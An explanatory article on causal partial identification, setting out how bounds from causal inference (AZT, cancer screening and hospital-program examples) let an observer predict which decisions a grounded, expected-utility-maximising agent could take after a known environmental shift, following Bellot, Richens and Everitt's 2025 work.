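# Predicting how decision-making agents act in new environments: causal partial identification

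## Causal models and partial identification

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a firm or a program that recommends medical treatment. People often observe an agent in one setting and then have to rely on it in another. Suppose a hospital has two years of records from a treatment program, listing the information the program received about each patient, the treatment it recommended and how the patient fared. The hospital now wants to run the program in a clinic where every patient also takes a second drug, which brings blood pressure to a fixed healthy level. Some patients in the old records had the same blood pressure, but for other reasons, such as youth, exercise or luck. The hospital wants to know what the program will recommend in the new clinic before using it there.

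The records narrow down what the program can do next, but they do not settle it. If the program chooses as though it had a view of what causes what, the records limit what that view can be, and therefore which choices it could lead to. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives those limits for an agent that picks whatever its own causal model rates highest. It uses older methods from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and from econometrics, where the same problem arises in studying the effects of drugs, vaccines and schooling.

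### Models, interventions and shifts

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of other variables and hidden causes, with a probability distribution over the hidden causes. No variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the definition with a dice game. Someone rolls two fair dice, U1 and U2, out of sight and announces only their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. The dice are the hidden causes, the sum and difference are the observed variables, and each of the 36 possible rolls has probability 1/36. The difference is zero for the six doubles, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. A sum of 2 can only come from two ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

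An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the dice game, do(X = 2) means that the announcer calls "two" whatever the dice show. The dice roll as before and the difference still depends only on them, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6. The forced call carries no information about the dice, whereas an honest "two" makes a double certain. In general, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when X is set to x in every case, while P(y | x) is its probability among the cases where X happened to equal x.

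A shift is any change in how one or more variables, written Z, are determined in the new environment. The change can be in the function that determines a variable, in the distribution of the hidden causes that feed into it, or in both. For example, there is a shift on X if a new announcer reports the larger die instead of the sum. An intervention is a shift in which the new function is a constant. The second drug at the clinic is an intervention because it sets every patient's blood pressure to one known level. If the clinic instead served older patients with higher blood pressure, that would also be a shift, but a much less definite one.

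### Why a record does not fix the effect of an intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do-notation, sorted causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom reveals about a disease, and doing covers questions such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Whether it was the aspirin that stopped yesterday's headache is a question of imagining, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that higher layers determine lower ones, and that plain observation is an intervention on no variables.

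Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one layer leave questions at higher layers open (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem). "Almost all" means that exceptions exist but have measure zero, so a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. Collecting more data from the same layer or using more computing power does not answer the open questions.

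For example, an observer might record a lamp and a fan over many days and find them both on half the time and both off the other half. In one house, a wall switch turns on the lamp, and a light sensor starts the fan whenever the lamp is lit. In another house, the switch powers the lamp and the fan separately. Both houses produce the same record, so the observer cannot tell from it which house it came from. But if someone puts a battery in the lamp so that it stays lit, the fan will always run in the first house and still run only half the time in the second.

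An agent's record is somewhat richer than this because it can show what followed each decision, and a decision is a sort of intervention. But nobody in the hospital's case had intervened on blood pressure, so for that variable the record is purely observational, like the one about the lamp. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of a medical agent that give the same probabilities for everything in the record but differ on which treatment is better once a drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows that the problem persists without chance. It studies finite, deterministic models that share a history but behave differently under intervention, and measures how far beyond observation one must go to tell them apart.

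### Identification, full and partial

A quantity is identified when only one value of it is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. It is partially identified when more than one value is compatible but the data and assumptions rule out some conceivable values. This definition of partial identification follows *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) requires only that more than one value be compatible with the data. The stricter definition is more useful for prediction because it separates questions with a partial answer from questions with none.

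For example, a pollster asks 100 people whether they favour a proposal, 80 reply, and 60 of those say yes. The data identify the response rate, which is 80%, but only partially identify the share of the 100 who favour the proposal. That share could be anywhere from 60%, if all 20 people who didn't reply are against it, to 80%, if all 20 are in favour. The interval is 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are missing.

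The effect of an intervention has the same form, with "what would have happened" in the place of the missing replies. Let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1, and let Y_z stand for the value that Y takes under do(z). Divide the cases into those where Z equalled z anyway and those where it did not:

E[Y | do(z)] = E[Y_z | Z = z] · P(z) + E[Y_z | Z ≠ z] · (1 − P(z))

In the first group the intervention changes nothing. Z would have been z without it, every later function receives the same inputs, and so Y_z is just the Y in the record. The first average is therefore E[Y | z], which anyone with the data can compute. The second average is the outcome that the other cases would have had if Z had been z. No record contains it. It is a counterfactual, of the type that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places in the third layer: the result of one treatment among people who in fact received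 another. All that is certain about it is that an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is itself between 0 and 1. Putting in first 0 and then 1 gives the no-assumption bound:

E[Y | z] · P(z) ≤ E[Y | do(z)] ≤ E[Y | z] · P(z) + 1 − P(z)

The interval's width is 1 − P(z), the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The recorded average E[Y | z] affects where the interval lies but not how wide it is. The interval is narrow if Z = z was common in the record, but if Z = z never occurred, it runs from 0 to 1 and is uninformative about do(z). An outcome on any other finite scale can be rescaled to fit this method, but Richardson and colleagues point out that if an outcome has no upper or lower limit, the effect of a treatment has no limit either.

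### The bound at work

Richardson and colleagues apply the bound to a made-up study that the epidemiologist James Robins used in 1989. Of 2,000 patients with HIV, 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 chose not to, and 500 people died in each group. If everyone had taken AZT, the 500 deaths among the takers, 0.25 of all patients, would still have occurred. Anywhere from none to all of the other 600 patients, 0.30 of the total, could have died, so the risk of death (Y = 1) under do(AZT) is between 0.25 and 0.55. The same reasoning for do(no AZT) gives 0.25 to 0.95, a wider interval because fewer patients went without the drug.

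The effect of AZT is the difference between the two risks, and it can be anything from −0.70 to +0.30. A direct comparison of the groups gives 500/1400 − 500/600, or about −0.48, but the people who chose the drug may have differed from the rest in other ways. For any comparison of treatment with no treatment in a single population, the interval is exactly 1 wide, because the two groups together make up the whole population. It also always contains zero, because a model in which the treatment affects no one and the groups differed from the start fits any data of this kind. When an agent compares two decisions under the same intervention, however, the interval can lie wholly on one side of zero.

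Real data show how wide the intervals can get. Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015) used a Norwegian trial in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*. The trial invited randomly chosen people to a single screening for colorectal cancer. About a third of those invited did not attend, and people who were not invited could not get the screening. The counts below are for ages 55 to 64, and the outcome is a diagnosis of colorectal cancer within ten years.

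| Intervention and people counted | Number of people | In that condition in the record | Cancers among them | Ten-year risk under the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone; whole trial | 54,741 | 8,846 (16.2%) | 97 | 0.2% to 84.0% |
| Screen no one; whole trial | 54,741 | 45,895 (83.8%) | 667 | 1.2% to 17.4% |
| Screen everyone; invited group only | 13,652 | 8,846 (64.8%) | 97 | 0.7% to 35.9% |

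The first two rows use no assumptions. The risk with screening could reach the upper limit of 84% only if every unscreened person would have developed cancer if screened. No doctor believes that, but ruling it out takes medical knowledge beyond the 54,741 records. The third row uses the random invitation and assumes that the invitation affected cancer only through screening. The invited group can then represent everybody, and most of that group was screened, so P(z) in the same formula is larger and the interval shrinks by more than half. Under the same assumption, the risk without screening is a single number, 1.4%, which is the risk observed in the uninvited group. Swanson and colleagues note that the assumption could fail if the letter alone made people think about cancer and change their habits.

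An added assumption can even determine the sign of an effect. In the AZT study, suppose the patients who chose the drug were sicker, meaning that they would have been at least as likely to die as the others if everyone had taken it, and also if no one had. The interval for the effect then shrinks from [−0.70, +0.30] to [−0.70, −0.48]. Under this assumption, AZT lowers the probability of death by at least 0.48, whereas without it, we could not tell whether AZT helped. The narrowing comes entirely from the assumption, which cannot be tested with the study's data.

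### Tight bounds

A bound is tight, or sharp, when some model that fits all the information attains it. In the lamp and fan example, the lamp was on half the time, so P(Z = 1) = 0.5, and the fan always ran when the lamp was on, so E[Y | Z = 1] = 1. The formula puts the fraction of time the fan runs under do(Z = 1) between 0.5 and 1. The house with separate wiring gives 0.5 and the house with the sensor gives 1. Since either house could have produced the record, no argument from the same record can shorten the interval.

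Each end of the AZT interval also corresponds to a specific, if strange, model. For the upper end, Richardson and colleagues describe a hidden trait shared by everyone who refused AZT and absent in everyone who took it. People with the trait would die if they took AZT, and people without it would survive if they didn't take it. Nothing in the 2,000 records contradicts this model.

Tightness is different from width. An interval from 0 to 1 can be tight if the record has no bearing on the question, and a fairly short interval can be loose if its derivation left some information unused. The difference matters for predicting an agent because a loose bound may leave open an action that a better derivation would exclude. When a tight bound leaves an action open, the agent would take that action in at least one model consistent with everything the observer knows.

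All these intervals also depend on the probabilities in the record being exact. Estimating those probabilities from a sample adds error at both ends of each interval. Collecting more cases reduces that error but doesn't change the width, 1 − P(z), as long as the new cases arise in the same way as the old ones.

### Where the method came from

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) traces the idea of partial identification back at least to the early twentieth century. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case limits for missing survey replies but abandoned them because they were so often too wide to use. Robins in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski in 1990 independently derived the bounds for treatment effects. Manski also derived tight bounds for cases with an instrument, as *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment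 Effect* recounts. An instrument, such as the screening invitation, changes who gets a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Alexander Balke and Pearl published further sharp bounds for instruments in 1997.

Cochran complained that intervals that usually contain zero are of little practical interest. The complaint still has force, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* repeats it. Econometricians have mostly responded by treating the no-assumption interval as a starting point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions and reporting how much each one shortens the interval, so that readers can see which parts of a conclusion come from the data and which from the analyst's assumptions.

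## How the agent and its decision history are modelled

The bounds in the AZT and screening studies concern one unknown model, which describes how the real world works. Predicting an agent involves a second unknown model, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about how the world works, and these can be wrong. The observer needs a way to infer the agent's view of events from a record of what really happened.

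Bellot and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, presented this work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. They ask how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and how reliably those beliefs predict what the agent will do in untested situations. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets their assumptions.

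Researchers in two older fields, inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning and revealed preference in economics, study the related problem of inferring an agent's objective from its choices. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer has a record of how well the agent met its objective, and treat the agent's model of cause and effect as the unknown. They ask only which decisions the models that fit the record could lead to, without trying to list every such model.

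### Two models over the same variables

One structural causal model, M, describes the real environment. Another, M̂, is the agent's model of that environment, or its world model. Both contain the same observed variables, including the agent's decision D, the context C and the utility Y. The context is what the agent sees before it decides, such as a patient's age and symptoms. The utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things turned out, such as the score engineers used to train the agent. The models can also include other variables, such as a blood pressure reading Z that the agent doesn't see before deciding. The two models may differ in which variables affect which, in the functions that compute them and in the probabilities of the hidden causes.

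Let P_d(v) be the probability that the variables take the values v in the real environment when every case receives decision d, and let P̂_d(v) be the same probability in the world model. A belief is any probability computed from the world model. If P̂_d(Y = 1) = 0.8, the agent believes that decision d has an 80% chance of a good outcome. A belief need not be a strong conviction, and Bellot and colleagues remark that "credences" or "subjective probabilities" might be better terms.

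A world model also yields beliefs about situations the agent has never met. One example is the probability of a good outcome from treatment d if a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure fixed. The hospital needs to know such beliefs to predict how the program will act in the new clinic.

A structural causal model has no loops, so Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. For example, a program's recommendations could change which patients come to the clinic, and those patients could then change the recommendations.

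### What it means to attribute a world model

Bellot and colleagues use the world model as a mathematical description of the agent's behaviour and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. Their example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures cause food shortages. This description helps people predict how bears will act as the climate changes, even if nobody finds such a belief in the bear's brain.

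This way of thinking comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who set it out in *True Believers* (1981). The observer decides to treat a system as rational and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then works out the system's desires in the same way and predicts that it will act on them, given those beliefs. The method works on people, most other mammals and even a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough.

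Dennett went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. The bounds don't depend on that argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept some version of the view that beliefs are representations in the mind. Someone who holds it can use the same predictions and still deny that a thermostat or a treatment program believes anything.

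If a world model is only a description, though, it may be too easy to find one that fits. A method that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage finds beliefs and a utility that make an agent's choices optimal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the extreme case of an agent that picks at random. The method may work even for this agent, since any choice is optimal in a world model where all decisions are equally good. A good fit to past choices therefore doesn't show that the agent learned anything about the world.

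The assumption can be false because the same world model must also account for what the agent does after the shift. For example, a program might choose treatments by looking up each patient's symptoms in a fixed list. Its choices in the old clinic may fit a sensible world model perfectly. But if a different treatment is best in the new clinic under every world model that fits the old records, the prediction will be wrong, because the program will keep using its list.

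### From beliefs to choices

The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility in its world model. In context c, this is the decision d that maximises

Ê[Y | do(d), c]

where Ê stands for an average computed in the world model. After a shift σ, the agent makes the same comparison with do(σ, d) in place of do(d). This means that the agent has to take the shift into account. If nobody tells the program about the second drug and it has no other way to find out, it will go on choosing as if it were in the old clinic.

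An agent can satisfy this assumption without calculating anything, and it can still choose badly because its world model may be wrong. But the assumption excludes agents that follow certain rules regardless of expected utility. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system trained never to pick a harmful action.

Expected utility depends on both what the agent wants and what it believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. An observer who sees a person leave without one can't tell whether they expect sunshine or like getting wet. In their main results, Bellot and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the record contains the utility the agent actually maximises. For a program trained on a known score, that score is the natural candidate, although the program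 may end up maximising something slightly different.

The remaining assumption, grounding, connects the world model to the real environment. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d and all values v,

P̂_d(v) = P_d(v)

The agent has correct beliefs about what follows each of its decisions in its environment. These beliefs cover every variable in the model, so the agent is also right about how common each context is and how often each side effect occurs. Bellot and colleagues think this assumption might be reasonable if the agent learned by reinforcement learning in that environment, trying out decisions and adjusting to the rewards.

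Dennett proposed a similar rule for everyday use, that we credit a system with all the relevant truths its experience has made available. He admitted that the rule credits people with somewhat too much, because they forget things, and misses their false beliefs. The same objection applies to exact grounding, which a real agent may meet only approximately.

Grounding is also limited to the effects of the agent's own decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. The program's model may have exactly the right success rate for each treatment but the wrong explanation for it. For example, the model may treat healthy blood pressure as a cause of a treatment's success, when healthy blood pressure is just common among patients who would have recovered anyway. In the old clinic, this mistake doesn't affect the program's choices. The hospital can predict them by computing the average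 utility of each treatment in each context and expecting the program to pick the treatment with the highest. In the new clinic, where a drug changes blood pressure directly, the mistake can change which treatment the program picks.

### Recovering the effect of each decision

A decision history contains what the agent saw, what it chose and what followed. Bellot and colleagues leave out anything the agent says about its plans, such as a chatbot's answer when asked what it would do in the new clinic, because what a system says may not match what it does.

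The definition of grounding uses P_d, the probabilities that would hold if every case received decision d. In practice, an agent gives different decisions to different cases. It follows a policy π(d | c), which is the probability that it chooses d in context c, and the history shows the resulting probabilities, P_π. Bellot and colleagues prove a lemma (Lemma 1) that recovers one from the other:

P_d(y, c) = P_π(y | d, c) · P_π(c)

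Here y stands for the values of all variables other than the context and the decision, including the utility. Contexts arise before the decision, so forcing the decision doesn't change how common each one is, and P_d(c) = P_π(c). The agent has no information beyond the context, so among cases that share a context, any remaining variation in its choices is random. The cases that received d are then the same, on average, as those that did not, and P_d(y | c) = P_π(y | d, c). Multiplying the two equations gives the lemma, which holds however the variables affect one another.

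Suppose a program treats 1,000 patients and observes that 600 have a mild illness and 400 a severe one. In 90% of cases it picks the treatment that works better for that kind of patient, and in the other 10% it tries the alternative to learn.

| Context | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | d0 | 540 | 486 | 0.9 |
| Mild | d1 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Severe | d0 | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |
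| Severe | d1 | 360 | 180 | 0.5 |

Overall, 498 of the 580 patients on d0 recovered (86%), compared with 228 of the 420 on d1 (54%). But d0 went mostly to patients with a mild illness. The lemma corrects for this by weighting the recovery rate in each context by how common that context is. If everyone received d0, the recovery rate would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. If everyone received d1, it would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68. A grounded program's beliefs match these corrected rates, which make d1 slightly better for the patients as a whole.

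The lemma works only if the agent takes every decision at least sometimes in every context. If the program had never given d1 to a patient with a mild illness, the second row of the table would be empty, and the record would not show what d1 does for such patients. Such gaps generally make predictions less precise.

This condition is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent always picks the best option, because such an agent would never try d1 on a mild case. The history therefore has to come at least partly from a period of exploration. Bellot and colleagues think this might be reasonable for an AI system that explores before it settles on a course of action. The exploration can be rare if there are enough cases.

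*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in recordings of several expert agents acting together. When hidden circumstances fully determine what an expert does, the data can't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the circumstances. The paper's remedy is to add random variation to every agent's actions during data collection. It also derives a bound on the learned model's prediction error, and this bound falls with the square root of the strength of the variation.

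The lemma also requires the observer to see all the inputs the agent used. Suppose the hospital's log left out how ill each patient was. The hospital could not separate patients by severity, so it would take 86% and 54% as the effects of the two treatments. It would wrongly conclude that the program believes d0 to be far better for the average patient, and the error would affect any prediction based on those figures.

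*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) notes that agents often observe things that are hidden from whoever is modelling them, so their decisions can reveal something about the world. These hidden observations are an obstacle to applying Lemma 1, though a smaller one for software, whose inputs a hospital can log, than for a doctor, who may react to a patient's colour or tone of voice without writing it down.

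### One history and two possible choices

Even with unlimited records and both conditions met, the records may not determine what the program would choose in the new clinic. Bellot and colleagues show this with a small example, the first medical case. A program chooses between treatments d0 and d1 without seeing anything about the patient beforehand. Z = 1 means the patient's blood pressure is at the healthy level, and Y = 1 means the patient does well. Since there is no context, Lemma 1 reduces to P_d(z, y) = P_π(z, y | d).

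A hidden cause U sums up everything else that matters about the patient, such as fitness and attitudes to health. It has five possible values, each with probability 0.2. Z equals 1 when U is 1 or 4 and equals 0 otherwise, so 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Two world models agree on all of this but compute the outcome differently:

| World model | Treatment | If Z = 1, the patient does well when U is | If Z = 0, the patient does well when U is |
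|---|---|---|---|
| A | d0 | 4 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| A | d1 | 1, 3, 4 or 5 | 2 or 4 |
| B | d0 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| B | d1 | 1 or 4 | 1 or 2 |

A patient with U = 3 has Z = 0 in the old clinic, so the last column applies. Both models give a good outcome with d0 and a bad one with d1. In the new clinic the second drug sets Z to 1, so the column for Z = 1 applies. Model A now gives a bad outcome with d0 and a good one with d1, while model B's outcomes stay the same. The next table covers all five values of U. The history columns apply to both models, because the models agree there in every row.

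| U | Z in the history | Y in the history, d0 | Y in the history, d1 | A with Z set to 1, d0 | A with Z set to 1, d1 | B with Z set to 1, d0 | B with Z set to 1, d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

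The hospital can't observe U, only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Models A and B give the same frequencies, so more records would not distinguish them. In both, for instance, 40% of patients on d1 have healthy blood pressure and do well, and none have healthy blood pressure and do badly. Both models are valid, meaning they are consistent with the decision history and all the assumptions. In the old clinic, both also lead to choosing d1, which has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for d0.

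In the new clinic, the program with world model A expects 0.8 from d1 and 0.2 from d0, so it picks d1. With world model B, it expects 0.4 from d1 and 0.8 from d0, so it picks d0 instead.

In the old clinic, every patient with healthy blood pressure had U = 1 or U = 4. Among these patients, d1 worked every time and d0 worked half the time. The second drug also gives healthy blood pressure to patients with U = 2, 3 or 5, whom these success rates don't cover. The rates alone therefore don't show that d1 is the better choice once everyone's blood pressure is healthy.

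The example also shows that grounding guarantees little about performance in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues let model A be the real environment and model B the program's world model. The program then picks d0 in the new clinic and predicts that 80% of patients will do well, but only 20% do. With d1, 80% would have done well. The program was right about every effect of its treatments in the old clinic, and nothing that happened there could have revealed the mistake.

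For the same reason, the hospital could not answer the question by studying the second drug itself. A trial might show that model A is correct and that d1 is the better treatment. The hospital would then know what the program ought to choose, but it would still need a reason to think that the program's world model agrees with the trial. The decision history doesn't provide one here, because 60% of the patients in it had Z = 0, and it doesn't constrain the program's predictions of how those patients will respond once Z is 1.

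## Bounds when the change in the environment is known

In the first medical case, the hospital's records fit two world models that favour different treatments in the new clinic, so the hospital can't predict the program's choice. With other records, the hospital may be able to exclude a treatment, for example if most patients in the old clinic had healthy blood pressure anyway, so that the second drug changes little. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition for excluding a treatment under shifts of the form do(z), which set one or more variables Z to known values z and which the agent knows about.

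### The preference gap

The preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's world model after the shift σ:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

The gap is positive when the agent prefers d to d* in context c and negative when it prefers d*. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer can't compute the gap without knowing which world model the agent has, but can look for the gap's smallest and largest values across all valid models. If the smallest value is above zero, the agent prefers d to d* under every valid model, so it will not choose d*.

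An agent is weakly predictable, for a given shift and context, if at least one decision is suboptimal in every valid model. It is strongly predictable if the same single decision is optimal in every valid model. The two definitions are equivalent for a program choosing between two treatments, because excluding one leaves only the other. With ten treatments, weak predictability might exclude only one, but that may still be worth knowing if the excluded treatment is the dangerous one. Bellot and colleagues describe weak predictability in such a case as an important safety guarantee.

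### Two treatments and no context

The second medical case differs from the first only in that 80% of patients in the old clinic had healthy blood pressure, instead of 40%. The program still chooses between d0 and d1 without seeing anything about the patient. Among patients with healthy blood pressure, d1 still works every time and d0 works half the time.

Of 1,000 typical patients in the new clinic, all on d1, 800 would have had healthy blood pressure without the second drug. The drug changes nothing for them, so d1 works for all 800, and a grounded program predicts this too. The other 200 have healthy blood pressure only because of the drug. The records contain no patients like them, so the number who do well on d1 can be anywhere from 0 to 200, depending on which valid model is used. The program therefore predicts between 800 and 1,000 successes from d1. For d0, it predicts 400 successes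 among the first 800 patients and between 0 and 200 among the rest, or 400 to 600 in total. The lowest figure for d1 is above the highest for d0, so the program will choose d1.

In both cases, the smallest preference gap is the lowest value for d1 minus the highest value for d0, and the largest gap is the highest value for d1 minus the lowest value for d0.

| | First medical case | Second medical case |
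|---|---|---|
| Share with healthy blood pressure in the history, P(z) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of d1 once Z is 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Expected utility of d0 once Z is 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Preference gap, d1 over d0 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Bellot and colleagues report the first interval as two minimum values, −0.4 for d1 over d0 and −0.8 for d0 over d1. When the outcome is simply good or bad, they write the smallest gap as

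P_d1(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d0(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

In the first case this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and in the second it is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2.

World model B from the first case reaches the lower end of its interval, because it assigns expected utilities of 0.4 to d1 and 0.8 to d0. World model A gives a gap of 0.6, a little short of the upper end. If we change model A so that patients with U = 2 also do well on d1 once the drug has corrected their blood pressure, the gap becomes 0.8. This change leaves the history the same, because nobody in the old clinic took the second drug.

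When the treatments don't influence blood pressure, the interval for the gap is 2(1 − P(z)) wide. The factor of 2 arises because each treatment has its own unknown results among the patients whom the shift changes. If nobody in the old clinic had healthy blood pressure, P(z) is 0 and the interval runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible gap.

### Deriving the bound in a context

Most agents receive some information before they decide. Suppose the program is told whether each patient has headaches. This makes the problem harder, because blood pressure might affect headaches. The second drug could then change which patients report headaches, so those who do in the new clinic might differ in kind from those who did in the old one.

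Fix a decision d. As before, P_d stands for probabilities when every patient receives d, and E_d will stand for the matching averages. The hospital can compute both from the history with Lemma 1. Let the natural value of Z be the value it would take under d if nobody set it. Let Y_z and C_z be the utility and the context after do(z). The expected utility in context c is the utility that comes from patients in that context, divided by the share of patients who are in it:

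Ê[Y | do(z, d), c] = Ê_d[Y_z · 1(C_z = c)] / P̂_d(C_z = c)

The symbol 1(C_z = c) equals 1 for patients whose context is c after the shift and 0 for everyone else.

To find a lower bound, start with the top of this fraction and divide the patients by their natural value of Z:

Ê_d[Y_z · 1(C_z = c)] = Ê_d[Y_z · 1(C_z = c, Z = z)] + Ê_d[Y_z · 1(C_z = c, Z ≠ z)]

For patients whose natural value is z, the intervention changes nothing, so Y_z = Y and C_z = C. Their term is then a fact about the old clinic, and by grounding the agent has it right. It equals E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z). The other term is unknown, but it can't be negative. Therefore

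Ê_d[Y_z · 1(C_z = c)] ≥ E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z)

The bottom of the fraction divides in the same way. A share P_d(c, z) of patients naturally have Z = z and are in context c. Among the remaining 1 − P_d(z), whose natural value of Z is different, anywhere from none to all could end up in context c after the shift:

P̂_d(C_z = c) ≤ S(d), where S(d) = P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)

Putting the smallest top over the largest bottom gives a lower bound, L(d):

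L(d) = E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z) / S(d)

The upper bound follows by applying the same argument to 1 − Y, the amount by which utility falls short of its maximum. This also lies between 0 and 1, so its average is at least

(1 − E_d[Y | c, z]) · P_d(c, z) / S(d)

Subtracting this from 1 and rearranging gives U(d), the most that d can be worth in any valid model:

U(d) = L(d) + (1 − P_d(z)) / S(d)

The preference gap for d over d* can't be smaller than L(d) − U(d*). Theorem 1 states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable under do(z) in context c if and only if there is a decision d* for which

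L(d) − U(d*) > 0 for some other decision d

Without a context, P_d(c, z) is P_d(z), each denominator is 1, and the formulas give the figures in the table for the two medical cases.

### A valid model that attains the bound

The derivation proves the "if" half of the theorem, that no valid model can make d* optimal when L(d) is greater than U(d*). The "only if" half requires showing that the bound is tight, which we can do by building a valid model that attains it.

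Starting from any valid model, we can keep the function for Z and change the functions for C and Y only for patients whose natural value of Z is not z, and only when Z has been set to z. In that situation, the new functions make the context c and the utility 1 if the decision is d* and 0 otherwise.

The condition that something has set Z to z is essential, but the notation in the proof by Bellot and colleagues is imprecise about it. Their formulas separate the cases by the natural value of Z alone, so read literally, they would also apply in the old clinic. Every patient there with unhealthy blood pressure would then show context c, do well on d* and do badly on everything else, which would normally contradict the records.

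The condition removes the contradiction. The functions for C and Y can depend on both the current value of Z and the hidden causes, which determine the natural value of Z. If the current value is z and the natural value is something else, an intervention must have set Z. This never happens in the old clinic, so the changed parts of the functions are never used there, and the model reproduces the records exactly.

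In the new clinic, every patient whose natural value differs from z is in context c, so the denominator of each fraction is as large as it can be. These patients have utility 0 under d and 1 under d*, so the average utility is L(d) under d and U(d*) under d*. The gap for d over d* is therefore L(d) − U(d*), and no larger lower bound is valid given the same information. Swapping the 0 and the 1 gives a model that attains the upper bound.

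This model is medically absurd, because in it a treatment cures everyone whose blood pressure the second drug has changed, while every alternative fails. But medical knowledge can't rule the model out, because it doesn't show what the program believes. For the same reason, a trial of the second drug couldn't settle the first case.

The construction also requires that Z can influence the context. If the context is the patient's age, a model in which a blood pressure drug changes it is invalid. Z also can't influence the context if it takes its value after the decision, because the agent sees the context before deciding. In such cases the condition in Theorem 1 is still sufficient to exclude a decision but no longer necessary, and a narrower interval holds. The problem doesn't arise when the agent sees no context, as in the two medical cases.

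### Why comparing pairs is enough

The condition in Theorem 1 is that a single alternative beats d* in every valid model. This is stricter than the definition of weak predictability, which requires only that d* is never the best option. In principle, different alternatives could beat it in different models.

The two conditions can come apart. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. Three of his six bets are enough to show the difference:

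| Bet | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff if heads has probability 28% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Safe bet | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Someone who maximises the average payoff will never take the safe bet, because the bet on tails is better if they think heads has a probability below 40%, and the mixed bet is better otherwise. But neither bet beats the safe one throughout the range, since the mixed bet is worse at 28% and the bet on tails is worse at 70%. An observer who compared the bets only in pairs would wrongly conclude that this person might take the safe bet.

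The literature on decisions with uncertain probabilities calls the two tests maximality and E-admissibility. An option passes the maximality test if, for each rival, some admissible probability makes the option at least as good as that rival. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, this probability may depend on the rival. E-admissibility requires a single admissible probability that makes the option at least as good as every rival. The safe bet passes only the maximality test. To find the E-admissible options, the paper suggests starting with those that pass the maximality test and solving a further optimisation problem for each.

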